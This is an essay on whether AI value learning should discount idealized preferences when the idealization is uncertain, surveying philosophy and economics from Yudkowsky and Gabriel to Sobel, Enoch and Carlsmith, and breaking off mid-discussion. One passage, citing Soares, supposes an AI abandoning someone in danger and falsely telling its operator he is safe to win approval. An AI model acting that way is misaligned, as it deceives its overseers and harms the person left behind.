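# Should value learning discount idealized preferences by the uncertainty of the idealization?

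## Stated, revealed and idealized preferences, and what it means to discount one

Value learning means inferring people's values from data, mostly what they say and do, so that an AI system can act on those values. Both words and actions can mislead, because people ask for and choose things they would not want if they knew more or had thought for longer. A system could try to correct for this by estimating what a person would want after informed reflection, but the estimate might be wrong. Whether that risk is a reason to rely more on what people actually say and do is a question for ethics and welfare economics as much as for machine learning.

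*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an early essay on what a very powerful AI system should aim at, describes a man called Fred who has to choose between two boxes, A and B, exactly one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and guesses that it is in box A, so he asks a friend to give him box A. The friend knows that the diamond is in box B.

The friend could tell Fred to ask for the other box, open both and let him look, hand over box B, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let Fred have his empty box so that he takes more care next time. It seems odd, though, to hand over box A and think that Fred has got what he wanted. Yudkowsky gives four accounts of why. First, Fred will be disappointed when he opens it. Second, he will predictably look back and wish he had picked the other one. Third, he wanted the box with the diamond all along, and "box A" was only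 his guess at which box that was. Fourth, he would have chosen box B if he had known where the diamond was. All four hold for Fred, but one can hold without the others. Someone who never finds out where the diamond was may be content with a lesser prize, even though he would have chosen differently had he known. Ideal-advisor theories in ethics develop the fourth account.

A stated preference is what a person says they want, including in instructions, ratings and survey answers. Fred's stated preference is for box A. A revealed preference is one that an observer attributes to a person to explain their choices. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) traces this idea to the economist Paul Samuelson in 1938. If Fred picks up box A himself, an observer who knows nothing about his guess will infer that he prefers A. Stated and revealed preferences are both actual preferences,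 meaning preferences a person has now, before any correction. An idealized preference is what a person would want for themselves under improved conditions, such as full information and careful reflection. Fred's idealized preference is for box B.

The idealization procedure is the specified set of improvements that takes a person from actual to idealized preferences. For Fred it consists of one fact, so most people would say "Fred wants box B" without noticing that they had imagined a better-informed Fred. In Yudkowsky's next example, which is much harder, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and the question is how he would want someone to write the code of a safe AI. He would need years of education, including answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and different versions of him would probably end up writing different code.

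A person's stated, revealed and idealized preferences can all differ. Someone may say that she wants to run before work, switch off the alarm every morning, and, if she knew what running was doing to her knee, want to swim instead. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, measure the gap between stated and revealed preferences. They start with the example of a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an enormous layover. In their experiment, 267 people made 13 choices between lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them, and then made 13 more choices themselves. An agent given only the earlier choices predicted 74% of the later ones, while an agent given only the written instructions predicted 71%. Two observed choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions. The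 difficulty seems to be in writing the instructions, because when an AI system wrote them instead, they did about as well as the choice data. About a quarter of the participants, however, conveyed their preferences better in words than through their choices.

### Value learning and inverse reinforcement learning

The case for learning values is that nobody knows how to write them down. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) compares this with recognizing cats in video, where a programmer cannot list the rules but can train a system on examples. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) use "value learning" more narrowly, to mean learning explicit specifications of values from human demonstrations, and know of no proposal that solves the whole problem. A system that only copies people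 will at best do as well as they do. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes a larger aim, which is to learn what humans care about well enough that a more capable system could serve it better than they do. For that, the system needs some account of which human actions are mistakes, and so it needs some form of idealization.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the best-studied technique for the job. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, a numerical score for what happens, and the system learns behaviour that earns a high total. In IRL, the system instead observes a person's behaviour and infers the reward function that the person is pursuing. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem for behaviour that is already optimal, and what the system infers depends heavily on that assumption. A learner that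 assumed Fred was choosing optimally, with full knowledge of the boxes, would conclude that he prefers an empty box to a diamond. Chatbot developers commonly use a related method, in which they ask people which of two answers they prefer, fit a model that scores answers accordingly, and train the chatbot to score well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) argues that this too counts as IRL, because it infers an underlying objective from human feedback.

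### What a system could serve

A technique for learning preferences does not settle which preferences to learn, or whether to serve preferences at all. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel sorts the options into six. The table lists each option with one difficulty he raises for it.

| Target | What the system does | A difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
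| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | Literalism: King Midas got exactly what he asked for |
| Expressed intentions | What the person means it to do | People can intend irrational, misinformed or harmful things |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour reveals they prefer | Many different preferences fit the same behaviour, and people choose badly |
| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | Nobody can observe these directly |
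| Interests or well-being | What is objectively best for the person | Other people have claims too |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that | Someone has to pick the values |

Gabriel also calls informed preferences "ideal preferences", and they are close to what "idealized preferences" means here. He favours the values option, in the form of principles that people with different moral outlooks could accept as fair. But according to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), the dominant approach in both the theory and the practice of alignment is to define values as preferences, often implicitly, because "reward" or "utility" stands in for "preference".

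His objections to revealed preferences fall into two groups, and the practical ones concern data. Any behaviour would be optimal under many different reward functions, so an observer has to make controversial assumptions about human rationality to choose among them. Choices also provide information only about situations that people actually meet. Emergencies are rare, but getting a person's preferences right may matter most in them.

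I think the philosophical objections are more fundamental, because more data would not resolve them. Gabriel sees no clear reason why revealed preferences should have authority over what an AI system ought to do. People choose things that harm them, out of ignorance, addiction, extreme impatience or a wish to hurt themselves. They also have preferences about other people's lives, including their sexuality, and some want others to suffer. Preferences also adapt to circumstances. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that someone who has lived with misfortune and little hope may accept deprivation more easily, and so may come to want less than they could reasonably claim.

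Moving to informed preferences deals with only some of this. It removes errors that come from missing facts and poor reasoning, which are Fred's only problem. It does little about malice or deliberate self-harm, since, as Gabriel notes with reference to David Hume, a person can be fully informed, reason well about means, and still have any end whatever. Excluding malicious preferences requires filtering what people want, which is separate from correcting their mistakes. Correcting mistakes also has a drawback, because the system's conclusions then depend on the method of correction as well as on the behaviour it observed.

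### Target and evidence

"Preference" can mean either the target a system should serve or the evidence it can observe. The computer scientist Stuart Russell separates the two in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. He proposes a machine whose only objective, its target, is to realize human preferences. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of evidence about them is human behaviour.

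This helps sort Gabriel's objections. The objection that many reward functions fit the same behaviour is about behaviour as evidence. The objection that people choose what harms them is mainly about behaviour as a target, so someone can accept it completely and still use behaviour as a source of information, just as a doctor learns from symptoms without wanting more of them.

Soares gives an example in which an operator's approval differs sharply from what the operator cares about. The operator has a friend who must go into hiding. The AI system can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, spend what it saves on making the operator's life more pleasant, and report that the friend is safe. An operator who trusts the report may well be happier with the second outcome. The operator's approval is evidence of what they want, but here it comes from a false belief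 about the friend they care about.

In the lottery experiment, Ellis and Huang scored both agents by how well they predicted people's later choices. The 74% therefore doesn't measure whether people would stand by those choices after thinking about them. This matters most for the participants who often showed Allais-type patterns, which are combinations of choices that the standard theory of rational choice under risk rules out. Both agents predicted these people's choices less accurately, and the advantage of choices over written instructions was largest for them. Their choices are also the ones a system might be most likely to correct.

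Choices are not always better evidence than stated preferences. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) cite a survey of about 22,000 Germans in which asking people how willing they were to take risks gave a fairly reliable estimate of their general attitude to risk. They also recognize "deep" preferences, the ones that would best satisfy a person's deep values and commitments, and judge these the hardest to elicit. They propose that systems not try to learn deep preferences, and that where these differ from what a user says and does, developers should impose constraints that do not come from the user. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes preferences as layered across time horizons and levels of abstraction, says it is unclear which layer is authoritative, and adds that people partly form their preferences while interacting with the system.

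### Three things "discount" can mean

Suppose an AI system acts for one person, and there is a strong case for making her idealized preferences its target. It uses her words, her choices and whatever else it knows to estimate what she would want under some idealization procedure. The estimate conflicts with something she actually prefers, and the system is unsure of the estimate, either because its information is poor or because there may be no single fact about what she would want. Should that uncertainty lead the system to give her actual preference more weight than it otherwise would? Discounting the idealized preference in this way could mean any of three things.

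An evidential discount gives less weight to an estimate of idealized preferences because the estimate is noisy. Suppose a man's sister asks for a cookbook for her birthday, but he suspects from one remark she made last year that she would enjoy a pottery course more. One remark is weak evidence, so he gives his hunch little weight and buys the book. He is still trying to give her what she would like best, and her request is better evidence of that than his hunch.

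A cautionary discount reduces the weight given to an idealized preference further than the best estimate warrants, to guard against the harm of acting on a mistaken idealization. Suppose a woman is clearing her father's flat while he is in hospital, and he has told her to keep a box of old letters. She thinks he would probably want them gone if he thought it over, because they upset him whenever he opens the box. She keeps them anyway, since shredding them could not be undone if she turned out to be wrong.

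Authority is a person's claim to have their own decision followed, whether or not it reflects their idealized preferences. Suppose a woman decides to leave a secure job and open a restaurant. Her friends have told her how many restaurants fail, and she has listened, but they are still sure she will come to wish she had stayed. They help her paint the dining room anyway because the decision is hers.

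Yudkowsky advises that in everyday life, a helpful person should go no further in working out a friend's wishes than the friend would easily accept. He thinks people are bad at guessing what others would want and too fond of meddling in their lives "for their own good". If the friend, Fred, says that he has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his answer. Yudkowsky limits this advice to dealings between humans, with exceptions such as parents and children. He does not think that a genie helps Fred by explaining that his wish is dangerous and then granting it when Fred angrily insists.

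The three discounts depend on different things. If the brother learned that his sister had been looking at pottery courses for months, the evidential discount would shrink and, with enough such evidence, disappear. If the daughter could store the letters out of her father's sight and bring them back whenever he asked, she could put them away without being any surer of his wishes. Even if the woman's friends were certain she would regret the restaurant, the decision would still be hers. So authority, if it counts for anything, does not depend on uncertainty about what she would ideally want.

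## Why defer to an idealized self

People are often wrong about what it would be like to get what they want. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. He also imagines someone who would love pineapple but has never tasted it and has no wish to. If a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they actually want, the woman would benefit from the marriage, while the other person would not benefit from eating pineapple.

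Both examples are a problem for subjectivism about well-being, the view that something is good for a person because she has the right sort of desire for it. Subjectivists think that desires make things good for people, which is a stronger claim than that desires are a reliable sign of what is good. Most subjectivists have responded by counting the desires a person would have if she were better placed to judge, rather than the ones she actually has.

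### Ideal-advisor theories

Ideal-advisor theories hold that a person's good, or what she has reason to do, depends on what an improved version of her would want or recommend. They differ on what to improve and on whether the improved person should choose for herself or advise the person as she is.

*Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View* (Jurjako, 2026) retells an example Michael Smith used, which can separate the main versions. A man loses a squash match so badly that he wants to hit his opponent over the head with his racket. He could hit him, walk over and shake his hand, or leave the court. If he walks over, he may well lose control and hit him.

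Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, identified the good with what a person would desire given a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what it would be like to have it. This idealization improves only the person's information. The squash player would know exactly how it feels to have injured someone, which would probably put him off. But if he foresaw all of it and was still angry enough to want to injure his opponent, nothing else in the definition would correct that desire.

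In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt used a process he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant available facts to mind. He counted a desire as rational if it would survive this process. The urge to hit the opponent would not be rational if it would fade after the player had pictured the injury twenty times.

The economist John Harsanyi, in an essay collected in Sen and Williams (1982), *Utilitarianism and beyond*, distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which show up in behaviour and may rest on mistakes, from their true preferences. True preferences are those the person would have with all the relevant facts, the most careful reasoning and a state of mind suited to rational choice. That last condition excludes the player's rage. If asked what he himself would like to do, the calm player would choose to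 go over and shake hands.

In "Facts and Values" (1986), Peter Railton instead argued that a person's good is what his improved self, as a fully informed advisor free of errors in reasoning, would want his actual self to want. An advisor who knows that the man on the court is still furious would want him to leave.

Smith applied the same idea to reasons for action. On what he called the example model, people should do what their fully rational selves would do, so the loser should shake hands, even though he may end up hitting someone. On the advice model, which Smith favours, the rational self considers the actual person's condition and tells him to leave politely. Smith's advisor also has a coherent set of desires, and Smith expects all fully rational advisors to agree in the end. Sobel (2017), in *How to be a Subjectivist*, doubts this, because immorality seems mean and selfish but not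 necessarily incoherent.

The difference between following an ideal self's example and following its advice matters in ordinary cases too. A man who drinks too much might like to have a good wine cellar if he had perfect self-control. A shopping assistant that bought what this ideal self would buy would harm the man, and the ideal self would advise against buying him the wine.

### Information, purification and laundering

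"What someone would want on reflection" can cover several largely unrelated corrections. Suppose a father is writing his will. He leaves the house to his elder son, not knowing that the son is about to emigrate. He means to divide his savings according to need, and has all the figures, but gives most to the child who happened to phone that morning. He leaves his younger son a painting on condition that the son never speaks to his sister again, because the father wants to hurt her.

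Information would change the decision about the house. The decision about the savings requires preference purification, which means reconstructing the preferences a person would have acted on without errors of reasoning. The father has all the facts about his children's needs, but he has let something influence him that is irrelevant by his own standards.

Preference laundering means excluding some preferences because of their content, even if they involve no error. The condition on the painting is a candidate for exclusion. The father may know exactly how much it will hurt his daughter and have thought about it for years.

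The standard argument for laundering preferences concerns which preferences other people are obliged to help satisfy. Goodin (2010, first published 1986), in *Laundering preferences*, points out that a morality based only on how far people get what they want treats feeding a starving person and indulging that person's sadism as equally good if they produce the same utility. Harsanyi excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice from the utilitarian sum, as well as replacing manifest preferences with true ones. He needed the extra step because, as Gabriel notes, correcting people's mistakes does little about malice. He justified it on moral grounds, since he thought people's obligations to each other rest on general goodwill, which does not require anyone to help with another person's hostility.

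Sobel's account of idealization gives a way to tell laundering apart from the other corrections. He requires an idealization to be procedural, meaning that it does not directly rule out any particular thing as an object of desire. Accurate forecasts and internal coherence meet this requirement, while laundering fails it by definition. A procedural idealization isn't necessarily sensible, since a theory that counted only the desires people have on Tuesdays would also be procedural. Sobel also requires the procedure to reveal what the person really cares about.

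Some proposals would launder preferences that are not malicious. Sen and Williams imagine a Mr A who does not want to read a certain book, but wants even more strongly that Ms B should not read it. They suggest that his stronger desire may deserve less weight, because what she reads is her business. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, considers laundering altruistic preferences as well as antisocial ones. One argument for excluding altruistic preferences is that including them leads to double counting. If a woman wants her neighbour to be happy, a sum that includes both her preference and his happiness counts his happiness twice. *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* raises this objection against Harsanyi, and concludes that the argument that took him from actual to informed preferences should have taken him on to happiness. The woman in this example has made no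 mistake and would not have to change her mind, because the problem is in how the sum is calculated.

Uncertainty about what the father would want on reflection affects these corrections very differently. Suppose an AI system is helping him draft the will. It may be unsure whether he would still leave the house to his son if he knew about the emigration. It may also be unsure whether favouring the child who phoned was a slip or a deliberate reward. In both cases, the system is trying to predict the father's considered view, and the less certain its prediction, the weaker its grounds for departing from what he wrote.

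The condition on the painting raises almost no such question. The system may be unsure of the father's motive, since perhaps the sister has been stealing from her brother and the father wants to protect him. But that uncertainty is about what he wants now, and why. If his motive is malice, the fact that he would endorse it after a year of careful thought would not strengthen his case. Someone can doubt that laundering is justified at all, but that is a moral doubt, and better predictions of what the father would want on reflection would not settle it.

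So if a system relies more on actual preferences because it can't predict what people would prefer on reflection, that is no reason to readmit the malicious ones. There may even be more of them to exclude, since some malice rests on false beliefs and would have disappeared with better information.

### Enoch's objection

David Enoch, in *Why Idealize?* (2005), argued that subjectivists have no good reason to idealize at all. The argument goes roughly as follows.

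1. Anyone who thinks that idealized desires make things good for people owes a reason for using those desires instead of the ones people have.
2. The natural reason for improving a procedure is that it then becomes a better guide to some truth that does not depend on the procedure.
3. Subjectivists think that no truth about a person's good is independent of her desires.
4. So they cannot give the natural reason for idealizing.
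5. The other reasons on offer fail too, unless subjectivists admit that they are revising the ordinary idea of value.
6. Without that admission, their idealization is ad hoc.

The claim about improving procedures rests on an analogy with a watch. Someone can make her watch more reliable by charging the battery or having it cleaned. This makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be correct, and charging the battery could not make the watch more accurate. Enoch thinks the same is true of a person's desires if they determine what is good for her. Giving her more information might change what she wants, but her new desires would be no more correct than her old ones.

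Subjectivists might answer that idealized desires give more plausible results, as with the doomed marriage. Enoch accepts this for the sake of argument. But many theories could be made to fit the plausible results, so a theory needs something else in its favour.

Another answer, from the philosopher David Lewis, appeals to what people do when unsure whether something would be good for them. They try to imagine it more fully, and they put more trust in the desires they form that way. Enoch replies that the best explanation of this habit is that people believe, rightly or wrongly, that they are discovering a value that was already there. He concedes that his argument does not work against subjectivists who say this belief is mistaken and propose to replace it. This is a large concession since, as Sobel notes, Brandt, Railton, Lewis and Bernard Williams all offered their theories as revisions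 of this kind.

Enoch also argues that idealizers bear the burden of proof. Railton wrote that it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to suppose that it might fail to engage him in any way. Enoch thinks this idea is appealing because it connects a person's good to that person as he actually is. If so, the natural form of subjectivism counts actual desires, and subjectivists add idealization to fix results that look bad.

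### Sobel's reply and the later debate

Sobel replies that idealization does track an independent truth, but the truth is about what the options are like, not their value. His example is a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order in case the first one tastes of toothpaste. Nobody involved needs to know which flavour should win, and the test can be double-blind. The precautions all help give her an accurate impression of each flavour, and her liking then settles which is her favourite.

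According to Sobel, a desire based on a false picture of something is in a sense not a desire for the thing as it is. The woman, for example, wants a marriage that she could not actually have. If desires are what make things good, it is natural to count the ones that respond to things as they are, and we can explain why without appealing to a standard of value outside desire.

Sobel also answers the objection that idealized preferences may be alien to the actual person. Someone who would like butter pecan ice cream if she tried it already has a connection to it, even though she does not want it now. Visitors to a town ask the locals about restaurants without worrying that the advice will impose alien desires on them. Sobel adds that someone rigging a theory to give convenient answers would be unlikely to choose this one, since critics often complain that nobody can know much about what a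 highly idealized person would want.

The reply seems strong, but it covers less than most ideal-advisor theories need. It justifies giving people accurate impressions of their options, which is close to what Sidgwick asked for. It does not obviously justify Harsanyi's careful reasoning or Smith's coherence, because a person can have a perfect forecast of each option and still reason badly. Sobel mentions another rationale that might help, that desires formed with full information are more rational, but he sets it aside.

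An anonymous referee also pointed out to Sobel a weakness in the ice cream test. The taster presumably already wanted a flavour she would enjoy. If so, the test only tells her how to get it, and no idealized desire is needed. Donald Hubin defends a subjectivism of this kind, which counts only actual intrinsic desires, the things a person wants for their own sake, and treats everything else as a question of means. Sobel answers that Enoch cannot make use of this, because Enoch asks both Hubin and idealizers why some desires should count and others not. That is a fair answer to Enoch, but it does not show that Hubin is wrong.

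Enoch was not persuaded. In his rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, he again points out that theorists who reduce normative truths to people's responses rarely let all actual responses count, and privilege some of them. His question to Hubin certainly applies to Sobel too. One can agree that an informed desire fits its object better and still ask why that should make satisfying it better for the person. Sobel would say that the informed desire is closer to what the person really wants. Their disagreement is probably about whether this is an explanation or a restatement of Sobel's view.

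Later defenders give other arguments for idealizing. Dale Dorsey argues that subjectivism itself requires it, though not in the way most subjectivists think. Jurjako, who is concerned with reasons for action, attacks the watch analogy with an analogy to colour. On one account of colour, for something to be green is for ordinary perceivers to judge it green in normal lighting. Colour then depends on people's responses, but the account specifies good conditions for those responses, so people can still be wrong about the colour of a thing they see in bad light. Jurjako thinks the real point of idealization is to allow for this kind of error. A theory of reasons has to leave room for people to be mistaken about their reasons, and it can do that without any truth that is independent of all human responses.

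His critics object that much less is at stake with colour; people who learned that their reasons depended on their own responses might conclude that they had no reasons at all. Jurjako is not very worried, because he thinks claims about reasons become claims about what a rational person would respond to, which can still guide people. He also denies that ordinary thought is as committed to independent values as Enoch supposes, and cites surveys in which people's views about the objectivity of morality are mixed or unclear.

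The colour analogy seems to show that Enoch's natural reason is not the only good one, but it is less clear that allowing for mistakes requires idealized desires. Regan Reitsma, a critic to whom Jurjako replies, discusses a drinker called Sippy, who wants a gin and tonic and doesn't know that the glass he is holding contains petrol. Reitsma explains Sippy's mistake using only Sippy's actual desire for gin and the fact that petrol will not satisfy it. He adds that reflection might do harm. If Sippy thought hard about dishonest waiters, he might become too frightened ever to drink in a bar again, and it is hard to see why that should determine what he has reason to do now. Jurjako answers that an advisor can take Sippy's present desires into account without going through the frightening reflection, and that Reitsma already assumes such an advisor when he talks about what is "rationally advisable"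 for Sippy. The two views are very similar on this case.

### What preferences are evidence of

These disagreements affect what a value learner is uncertain about. If idealized preferences constitute a person's good, her actual preferences matter to her good only as evidence of the idealized ones. On this view, the system should weigh her request by how much evidence it provides about what she would want if she understood her options better. This allows for an evidential discount, but treating her decision as authoritative would need a separate argument.

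If there is a good that is independent of what anyone wants, and idealization only tracks it, then idealized and actual preferences are both evidence about that good. Enoch's watch is a useful model of this, except that a system can never read the cleaned watch. It has the dirty watch, which stands for actual preferences, and a guess about what the watch would show after cleaning. The guess can be wrong, and even a clean watch can run slow. Actual preferences may also sometimes be better evidence than the guess, for instance when a person keeps avoiding a food that disagrees with her without having worked out why. Other evidence about the good, like the position of the sun in the analogy, might be better than either. Medical knowledge might be evidence of this kind if health is part of the good whatever people think of it.

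If actual desires constitute the good, the system has no idealized preferences to discount. It can still be unsure what a person wants for its own sake and how to get it for her. Fred, who asked for box A in the hope of a diamond, would still be better off with box B, which holds the diamond. But the system doesn't have to predict what different ends a better-informed Fred would have. This view differs from the others about the man who has never wanted pineapple. Even if the system correctly predicts that he would love it, on this view pineapple isn't good for him unless he already wants pleasant tastes in general, or something else that it would give him.

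Enoch objects to the claim that idealized desires make things good. Anyone who thinks there is an independent good to find still has the natural reason for idealizing, and Enoch agrees with Sobel that counting all actual desires as they stand gives hopeless results. So his objection doesn't support falling back on what people actually say and do.

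## When there may be no fact about what the ideal self wants

A widower asks an AI system to help him sell his house and move to a flat near his daughter. The system suspects that he would prefer to stay if he thought it over properly, but it isn't sure. Its uncertainty could be any of four kinds, and a probability makes straightforward sense for only one of them.

In the simplest case, the system knows what thinking it over properly would involve, but not how it would turn out. Suppose the idealization procedure is for him to spend two weeks in the flat and then decide, and the system puts the chance that he would keep the house at 70%. There is a fact about what he would decide, so more evidence about him should improve the estimate, and he could settle the matter by trying the flat. An evidential discount makes sense here because the estimate can be wrong and his request is evidence too.

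The system may instead be unsure which procedure is right. It might know that two weeks in the flat would make him want to stay, and that a month of talking to old friends would make him want to go. Someone who thinks there is a correct way for him to reflect can be 60% confident that it is the two weeks in the flat, just as people can be 60% confident in a moral claim. Someone who denies this can still give the two weeks a weight of 0.6, but that weight only measures how much somebody favours that procedure. It can't be inaccurate, so it gives no grounds for a discount.

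The result may also depend on the order or the accidents of reflection. Perhaps the right procedure includes both the fortnight and the talks, and whichever comes last determines the answer. The system can then work out the chance that a random order would end with him staying. If that chance is 50%, it is a genuine probability about the order, not about whether he really wants to stay, and learning more about him would not push it towards 0% or 100%.

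Finally, there may be no single fact about what he would want. This indeterminacy can come from sensitivity to order, from the lack of a correct procedure, or from his desires, if nothing in them settles how much his garden is worth to him compared with seeing his grandchildren during the week. It would then be a mistake to say that there is a 50% chance he would prefer to stay, because that implies that a better-informed system could find out. It would also make no sense to discount the answer "stay" for the risk of error, since neither answer would be an error.

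### Choosing an idealization procedure

Most of the reasons to expect indeterminacy concern the choice of idealization procedure. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has been drawn to an ideal-advisor theory of value, but he doubts that it can provide an authoritative standard. He contrasts people with a robot that has the goal of making paperclips written in a slot in its code. Anyone who made the robot cleverer could look in the slot to check that its goal had survived. People instead have a tangle of desires, habits and beliefs, which idealization is supposed to turn into coherent values. If the result defines what a person values, nobody can check the procedure by asking whether it preserved those values.

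The problem becomes clear when Carlsmith takes "full information" literally. A being that had it might need a brain the size of a galaxy, so he calls his own version "galaxy Joe". He imagines galaxy Joe showing him an ideal world, full of tiny mirrored machines that bounce light around in complicated patterns. They are computing something for which the present Carlsmith has no concept, a little like happiness but probably not conscious. Carlsmith could create that world or one full of happy puppies, whose appeal he can at least see. Galaxy Joe tells him that choosing the puppies would be a dreadful mistake. Carlsmith would agree if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe. But that doesn't tell him whether the process gave galaxy Joe insight or just made him alien, and he wonders whether that question has an answer.

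The problem arises even when the idealization is modest. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would convert him too. He may regard reading it as a kind of brainwashing, but afterwards he would think that it had opened his eyes. Should his idealized self have read it? A rule against influences that would work whatever their content would exclude an orator who can convince anyone of anything, but not the novel, which works because of its content. The rule would also exclude people's attachment to their home towns, which would have formed for almost any town, though few would call it brainwashing.

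Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing a procedure. One is to look for one that is privileged whatever the person thinks of it, and full information is the best candidate. It corrects mistakes about means, but people who favour idealization usually also want it to settle conflicts between ends. A woman who wants both to look after her parents and to work abroad could know every relevant fact and still be torn. If facts can't determine what people should want for its own sake, more facts won't help. A theorist can add empathy, vivid imagination or a calm mood to the procedure, but then has to explain why calm is better than passion, which looks like a value judgement. Carlsmith also asks whether someone deciding whether to put down an old dog should consult a vastly more intelligent version of the dog. If not, it is unclear why a similarly enhanced version of a person should have authority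 over that person.

Another way is to use the person's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences or how to revise them. Yudkowsky's proposal does this in part, since it appeals to what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were. This is attractive because the standard comes from the person. If the widower says he never trusts a big decision until he has talked it over with his brother, there is good reason to predict what he would want after that conversation, rather than after some exercise the system's designers prefer.

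Meta-preferences may be as muddled as other preferences, however. People can be torn about how to reflect, and their answers may depend on the weather or the last book they read. It is also unclear why a meta-preference should win when it conflicts with an ordinary one. A woman may want her colleague to suffer and wish she didn't want this. Most people would side with the wish, but perhaps because it is kinder, which is a reason to launder the other desire, and not because it is a meta-preference. And if meta-preferences settle how a person should reflect, nobody can be wrong about it, not even a sect member who sincerely prefers a procedure that never exposes him to doubt. People also revise their methods when they see the results. Someone who believes in strict consistency may reasonably relax it when she discovers that she would have to give up something she loves.

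That suggests asking which procedure people would choose if they were idealized, which is the last of Carlsmith's three ways. This is circular, because finding out what they would choose requires an idealization procedure. Accepting any procedure that people would endorse after going through it is too permissive. Someone who brainwashed a man into caring only about paperclips could probably also make him grateful for it. Checking each step with more reflection doesn't help either, because there is no clear reason to have ten copies of a person think about a step for a thousand years rather than a hundred copies for a million.

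These are good arguments against the idea that exactly one procedure is correct, especially if it involves vast changes, but they are weaker against modest idealizations. The widower's talk with his brother would take an evening, and he would recognize himself at the end of it. Carlsmith trusts galaxy Joe less than an imagined ghost of himself, who can go anywhere and watch anything but is not much cleverer than he is. A person could also improve in small steps, with each version trusting the next. The same questions would return after enough steps, but many decisions an AI system might help with don't need that many.

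### Too many lives, and too many ideal selves

Even if everyone agreed on full information as the procedure, one mind might not be able to carry it out. An ideal advisor is supposed to know what each life open to a person would be like and then compare those lives. Sobel, who later defended idealization with his ice cream test, argued in 1994 that this may be impossible. Some lives have to be lived to be understood, and what they are like depends partly on what the person living them doesn't know. For example, an advisor who remembers twenty years in a big city cannot experience the life of an Amish person who has never encountered the alternatives as that person does. She could live each life in turn and lose her memory in between, but she would need all the memories back to compare the lives. It is unclear from whose point of view she would then be judging.

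Connie Rosati made a related objection in 1995. What people can take in and appreciate depends on their personality and concerns, so acquiring information may change them. An advisor who could fully appreciate every life might be so unlike the actual person that her advice would carry no special authority.

Neither objection weakens the ice cream test much. Someone who has tasted vanilla can still appreciate chocolate, so the same person can judge both. Having a child, emigrating or joining a religious order may be different, since each can change the standards by which a person would judge it. An AI system is therefore more likely to find a definite answer to "which phone contract would she want if she understood them all?" than to "would she want children if she knew what it was like?"

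If no single advisor can take in everything, there may be several, and they may disagree. Horne, a philosopher who thinks subjectivists should idealize, imagines a woman called Greenie who wants health, close relationships and interesting work, and very strongly wants to protect the environment. Idealization would remove some of her options and add others she has never considered and would love. Her ideal selves might include a conservationist, a climate scientist, a green-technology banker and an eco-terrorist, all fully informed and coherent. The terrorist would horrify the conservationist and despise her for doing so little.

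Horne objects to choosing the ideal self closest to the actual Greenie, because several could be equally close and because closeness is an odd thing to favour when the reason for idealizing was that the actual person is ill-informed and confused. He also considers a vote among the ideal selves. Some voting rule could probably produce a winner, but Greenie could not work out the result and might have no motivation to follow it. Subjectivism would then lose the link between people's reasons and what moves them, which is much of its appeal.

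Horne's own solution gives the choice to the actual Greenie. She should do what one of her ideal selves would want her to do, the one she would choose to be if she were aware of them all. He compares this to appointing a trustee. Horne also answers the objection that this lets a confused person decide, when people's confusion was the reason to idealize. He replies that the candidates have already passed the tests of information and coherence, so she can't choose one that fails them.

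Here, actual preferences now select from a set of acceptable answers and do not have to be good evidence of anything. But the choice Horne relies on is also hypothetical, because nobody can survey all their ideal selves. If Rosati is right, someone who could appreciate them all would no longer be Greenie. Horne also accepts that the solution fails if this choice is indeterminate, which it may well be. Greenie might choose the banker after a month of unpaid bills and the conservationist after a walk in the woods.

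### The dispute over an inner rational agent

Economists have met a similar problem in studying choices that depend on apparently irrelevant features of a situation. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. The median was $7.12 among students who had received the mug first and could sell it back. Owning a mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as much, but that doesn't show which of the two prices is the mistake.

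Behavioural economists often treat such inconsistencies as errors and try to correct them through preference purification. Infante and colleagues object that this assumes an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts them. Psychologists can explain why people's choices vary with context, but no known theory explains how the inner agent would arrive at its preferences.

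Infante and colleagues take their main example from a cafeteria imagined by Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, in which customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent on the counter. Sunstein and Thaler want the cafeteria's director to arrange the food so that customers are better off by their own judgement. They count a choice as a mistake if the customer would have chosen differently with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues give these powers to an ordinary customer and call the result SuperReasoner. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cream cake. They ask whether he would still be more likely to take the cake if it were at the front.

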